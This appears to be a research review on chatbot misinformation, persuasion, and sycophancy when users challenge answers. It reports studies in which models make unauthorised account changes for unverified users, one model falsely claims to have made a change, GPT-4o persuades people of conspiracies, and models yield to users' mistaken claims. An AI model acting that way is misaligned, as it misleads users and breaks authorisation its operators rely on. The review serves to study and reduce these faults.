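BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study in *BMJ Open* that seems to contradict Cheon. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI). Graders rated half of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat and 20% highly), meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The graders paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

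Cheon tested whether an answer changed when the user became sceptical, while the audit assessed whether a single answer was good enough. A chatbot that gives believers and sceptics the same incomplete advice would pass Cheon's test but fail the audit.

The questions differed as well. Each of Cheon's prompts concerned one claim with a well-known answer. The audit included open-ended questions that asked for lists, and these produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. If someone asks which supplements build muscle fastest, a chatbot has to list some, even if few work. The chatbots did significantly better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer. They also did best on vaccines and cancer. Vaccines are the only subject both studies cover, so the studies conflict less than they seem to.

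We can't tell from the audit how often people get bad health advice. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge this may have overstated the problem. Their definition of bad advice is also broad enough to include answers that are accurate but incomplete. Still, the chatbots rarely hedged and refused to answer only two questions, so users could have learned little from the tone about which half of the answers to doubt.

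Later results vary with the questions asked. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on one type of wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a broader audit by Draelos and colleagues, which found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers to patients' requests for medical advice and 43.2% of Llama's. These studies used different standards, so they don't establish a rate of improvement.

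### Whether corrections change people's minds

A flag is useful only if it makes the user's beliefs more accurate. The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was just as large two months later.

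Those participants had agreed to a study and read several detailed replies on one subject. A flag is usually a sentence or two in an answer about something else, so its effect could be much smaller. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the effect depended on the model's use of facts and evidence. If that holds for shorter corrections, a chatbot that only reports a conflict with the consensus will persuade fewer people than one that also explains the evidence.

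Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that imitated street epistemology, a style of conversation that asks people how they reached a belief and how reliable that method is, without offering facts. The participants had rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they had at least some doubts. Their belief weakened significantly after they talked to the chatbot. But it also weakened when people wrote about their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

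These results come from ratings before and after a single session, so they don't show how long the change lasted. Some of the fall may also be a statistical artefact, because people chosen for giving a high rating will give a slightly lower one the next time, on average, even if nothing happens in between.

Reflection also lowered belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it lowered belief in conspiracy theories. A method that weakens any belief won't reliably make people more accurate. Reflection had no significant effect on the people most prone to conspiracy thinking, or on those who said it mattered most to them that the belief was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second group was simply the most confident.

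Conversation may do little to make a chatbot's arguments more persuasive. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Altay and colleagues in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food changed minds no more than a plain list of the same arguments. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* is more favourable to dialogue, concluding that corrections from AI can reduce false beliefs under some conditions, particularly when they are coherent, evidence-based and conversational.

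The same persuasive ability can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version had similar effects. Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, so training on users' ratings could reward this behavior. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the beliefs it had created.

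## Changing an answer only when the user gives a reason

When a chatbot corrects a user, the user may reply that the chatbot is wrong, and sometimes the user is right. The chatbot will drop correct answers if it always gives way and keep errors that users have found if it never does.

People face the same problem whenever they listen to someone. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them against misinformation from others. A vigilant listener judges both the speaker and the content of a message before accepting it. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust strangers because everyone watches where the others are going.

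Some psychologists think that people believe first and question later. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues add that people who become careful only when a situation calls for it must already be watching for such situations.

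Refusing every challenge is no better than accepting every one. If users challenge 100 answers and are right about half of them, a chatbot ends up with 50 correct answers whether it always yields or never does. More generally, let q be the share of challenges in which the user is right, H the rate at which the chatbot yields when the user is right, and F the rate at which it yields when the user is wrong. Challenges improve its answers overall if

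qH > (1 − q)F.

A chatbot that never changes its answer fails every user who has found a real error, even if it looks good when users are seldom right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both how often models correct their errors and how often they give in to mistaken users.

### What a user can offer

Suppose someone asks how many days there are from 27 February to 2 March 2028, and the chatbot answers three. The user can object in four ways:

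- **Bare assertion:** "No, it's four."
- **Claimed expertise:** "I'm an astronomer, and it's four."
- **A source the model can't open:** "The almanac on my desk says four."
- **A checkable argument:** "2028 is divisible by four, so February has 29 days."

The user is right. If the question had been about 2027, when the answer is three, a mistaken user could still have insisted on four, claimed to be an astronomer or cited the almanac, but the argument would have failed because 2027 isn't divisible by four.

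An assertion, a credential or a citation can still be a reason to work through the question again. If the user gives an argument that can be checked, the chatbot can also use it to decide where to look for the error.

### Measuring discrimination and readiness to yield

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure vigilance with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. The method assumes that each challenge produces some degree of conviction that the user is right, and that the model gives in if this conviction exceeds a threshold. Across questions, conviction follows one bell curve when the user is right and another when the user is wrong, and the method assumes that both curves have the same spread.

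The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is c. The model tends to keep its answer when c is positive and to change it readily when c is negative.

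A model with H = 0.38 and F = 0.11 has a d′ of about 0.92 and a c of about 0.77, since z(0.38) ≈ −0.31 and z(0.11) ≈ −1.23. Basta and colleagues adjust the rates slightly because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A model with H = 0.89 and F = 0.62 has the same d′ but a c of about −0.77. The first model would score far higher on a test that counted only how often a model gives in to wrong users, although both discriminate equally well.

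### Seven models under challenge

Basta and colleagues tested two GPT-6 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. They asked each model roughly 1,860 questions on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, four times each. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, then selected up to 150 it got right and up to 150 it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right and for the correct answer to those it had got wrong.

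The user disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand, but never gave an argument. So a model had to re-examine the question to tell whether it should change its answer. The table shows how often each model gave in. The disagreement figures include some conversations in which the user also mentioned a role, such as student or manager.

| Model | Disagreement: user wrong | User right | d′ | Textbook: user wrong | User right | d′ |
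|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 0.85 | 80.7% | 90.5% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 0.62 | 74.0% | 85.9% | 0.43 |
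| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | – | 96.0% | 98.0% | – |

Across all four kinds of pressure, d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8 for the GPT-6 models and below 0.9 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models. Llama yielded in 96–100% of conversations, too often to estimate its d′ reliably. It changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it yielded.

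Even the GPT-6 models kept their wrong answer more than half the time when a user correctly disagreed but gave no reason.

Five of the seven models yielded more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Citing a textbook also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at distinguishing correct objections from incorrect ones. The models couldn't open the textbooks, and the user never said what was in them. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so recognising the real titles should have made the task easier. The drop therefore can't be explained by the good and bad citations being perfectly matched.

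Stronger wording had little effect. Only Ministral 14B yielded more to stronger messages, and the GPT-6 models yielded less. Repetition had more effect. After up to five demands for the same answer, GPT-6 Luna Pro yielded to 21.3% of wrong users and 82.8% of right ones. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, was 1.72, so repetition mainly lowered its threshold for yielding.

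One weakness of the measure is that it compares different questions, because a model can't be both right and wrong about the same one. If the questions a model gets wrong are harder, their correct answers may also be harder for it to recognise.

How often a model gave in on answers did not predict whether it would give in on actions. In another experiment, each model played a customer-support agent that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama, never made an unauthorised change. Unlike the quiz questions, the system message gave them a clear fact to rely on. The main exception was Ministral 3B, which made the change in 36% of conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. Ministral 8B sometimes told users that it had changed the address when it hadn't. All the scenarios came from one template,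 so other kinds of action could give different results.

### Telling models to demand a reason

Basta and colleagues also tried an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to:

- treat insistence, repetition and claims of status as reasons to re-check an answer, not to change it;
- rework the problem if the user gives a specific argument, and change the answer only if the argument holds up;
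- ask for the user's reasoning if the user gives none;
- accept facts that only the user could know about their own situation.

This policy is close to ideal, but it mostly made models yield less whether the user was right or wrong. When users claimed expertise, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 0.97 to 0.11 when the user was wrong, and from 0.99 to 0.38 when the user was right. GPT-6 Luna also yielded less to both groups without getting better at telling them apart, and Ministral 3B hardly changed.

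At Llama's rates, the instruction helps only if users are right in less than about 59% of their challenges. If they are right in 50 of 100 challenges, Llama would end up with about 51 correct answers without the instruction and 64 with it. If they are right in 80, it would end up with about 79 without the instruction and 48 with it.

How the researchers selected questions may explain much of the loss in corrections. They kept only errors that a model had made four times in a row, so a re-check would often produce the same error. The simulated user also never answered when a model asked for a reason. A real user who was right might have given one, and the instruction could then have worked as intended.

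Only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones. Its only gain over a simpler warning not to agree too readily came when users cited textbooks. Llama yielded to 70.0% of wrong users instead of 96.0%, and still yielded to 96.5% of right ones. But citations were the only kind of pressure that differed between right and wrong users, so Llama may just have recognised the real textbooks.

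### Is the user's word evidence?

If people who state an answer are more likely to be right than chance, the statement itself is evidence. Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure of one of two possible answers, and a user who gets 70% of such questions right chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

The chatbot should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user gets 90% of such questions right, the chatbot's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch answers. On this view, a chatbot is sycophantic only if it changes its confidence more than the user's statement justifies.

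Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to a user's false claim as part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to new information. They tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using questions that each model normally answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a plausible wrong answer, and varied who endorsed it.

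The results mostly fit their argument. Models followed experts and reference works more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But models followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed third party, so they did give the user's word some extra weight.

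The researchers then told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim still had about the same effect. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading. Preference training may still have helped create the habit, because a model could learn to defer to users in training and continue when no user is watching.

Models that resisted users' answers also resisted answers from sources described as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted users' answers 21% of the time and those sources' answers 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 missed many useful corrections. Instructions designed to reduce sycophancy made models less likely to adopt answers from either users or these sources.

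To test whether deference to users and deference to reliable sources share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 parameters to zero in each of two smaller open models. They chose parameters that contributed to deference to users, but spared those that mattered for ordinary answers. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well on other tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen parameters were the same.

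This is good evidence that the two behaviours overlap, but not that they are inseparable. The behavioural tests also asked for only the letter of an answer, which may have made the two harder to separate. *Room to Reconsider* reports that caving in and self-correction look like one tendency when a model can't finish reasoning, but separate when it has room to reason. Self-correction then becomes the larger effect.

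### Training models to resist and accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to train both abilities in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, so each debate branched. A reply earned one point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. A correct reply followed by only two replies, both correct, therefore scored 3.

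The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. One version used only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another used only examples of accepting a correct one, and the balanced version used equal numbers of both. The table shows accuracy when the other speaker was wrong, so the model should have kept its answer, and when the other speaker was right, so it should have changed its answer.

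| Training | Mistral-7B: should keep | Should change | Llama-3.1-70B: should keep | Should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

If we count every failure to keep a correct answer as yielding, balanced training raised Llama's d′ from about 0.41 to 1.34. Training Mistral only to resist made it much less likely to change its answers, but its d′ fell from −0.26 to −0.38. Resist-only training didn't even help Llama keep its correct answers, possibly because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions.

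Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also investigated what made a balanced model switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers predicted its choice about 96% of the time, while how confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose the answer it found more plausible. This works for trivia it partly knows, but it does little to stop the model from accepting a plausible falsehood, and the model might not accept a true but surprising claim.

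Later work found the balance harder to achieve. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on four datasets. It measured how often models dropped a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected an error after reading a reference note.

Training models not to change an answer when the user gave no reason often made them worse at using evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B made such changes 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also used the reference notes to correct its errors 53.7 points less often. Training both skills together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the seven failures involved Qwen3-8B, which made unsupported changes much less often than the other models before training and so had less room to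 improve.

The same note corrected fewer errors, on average, when the user presented it as their own belief. For Qwen3-8B, the correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models give users less weight than reference works, but giving them less weight is a fault when the user's message contains the same evidence. Ma and colleagues' notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would have done well. A stricter test would include misleading notes.

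*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to separate pressure from evidence without further training. The model identifies which words in its input express pressure and which give relevant information. The method then reduces the influence of the pressure words on the answer and increases that of the relevant information. Because it relies on the model's judgement of what counts as evidence, a convincing but false statement might still influence the answer.

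In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and Collins (2026) tested AI agents that browsed dangerous websites, shopped among scams and repaired unsafe code. They found all the leading models highly susceptible to malicious advice. In their remedy, the model estimates how valuable an adviser's advice is, and a Bayesian calculation outside the model then determines whether the agent should act on it. This largely protected the agents from bad advice while still letting them benefit from good advice.

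### Arguments against every answer

A user might also question whether anyone can know anything, for example by citing the ancient sceptics to argue that nobody is entitled to assert anything. This argument counts against the user's answer as much as the chatbot's, so it gives the chatbot no reason to switch to the user's answer.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 such challenges, aimed at a model's knowledge, values, authority or identity. The share of challenges that made a model at least partly abandon its position ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super 120B to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. Most of these changes were partial, and complete reversals never exceeded 12.2%. Nemotron's good result was on single messages, and it often conceded more when a challenge continued over several turns. Countermeasures worked better for some models and kinds of challenge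 than for others.

The scores are approximate because it is hard to tell whether a model has partly given in or made a thoughtful concession. The automated judge and a human annotator agreed on whether the model had given in for 77.6% of replies, and two human annotators agreed on only 70% of a smaller sample.
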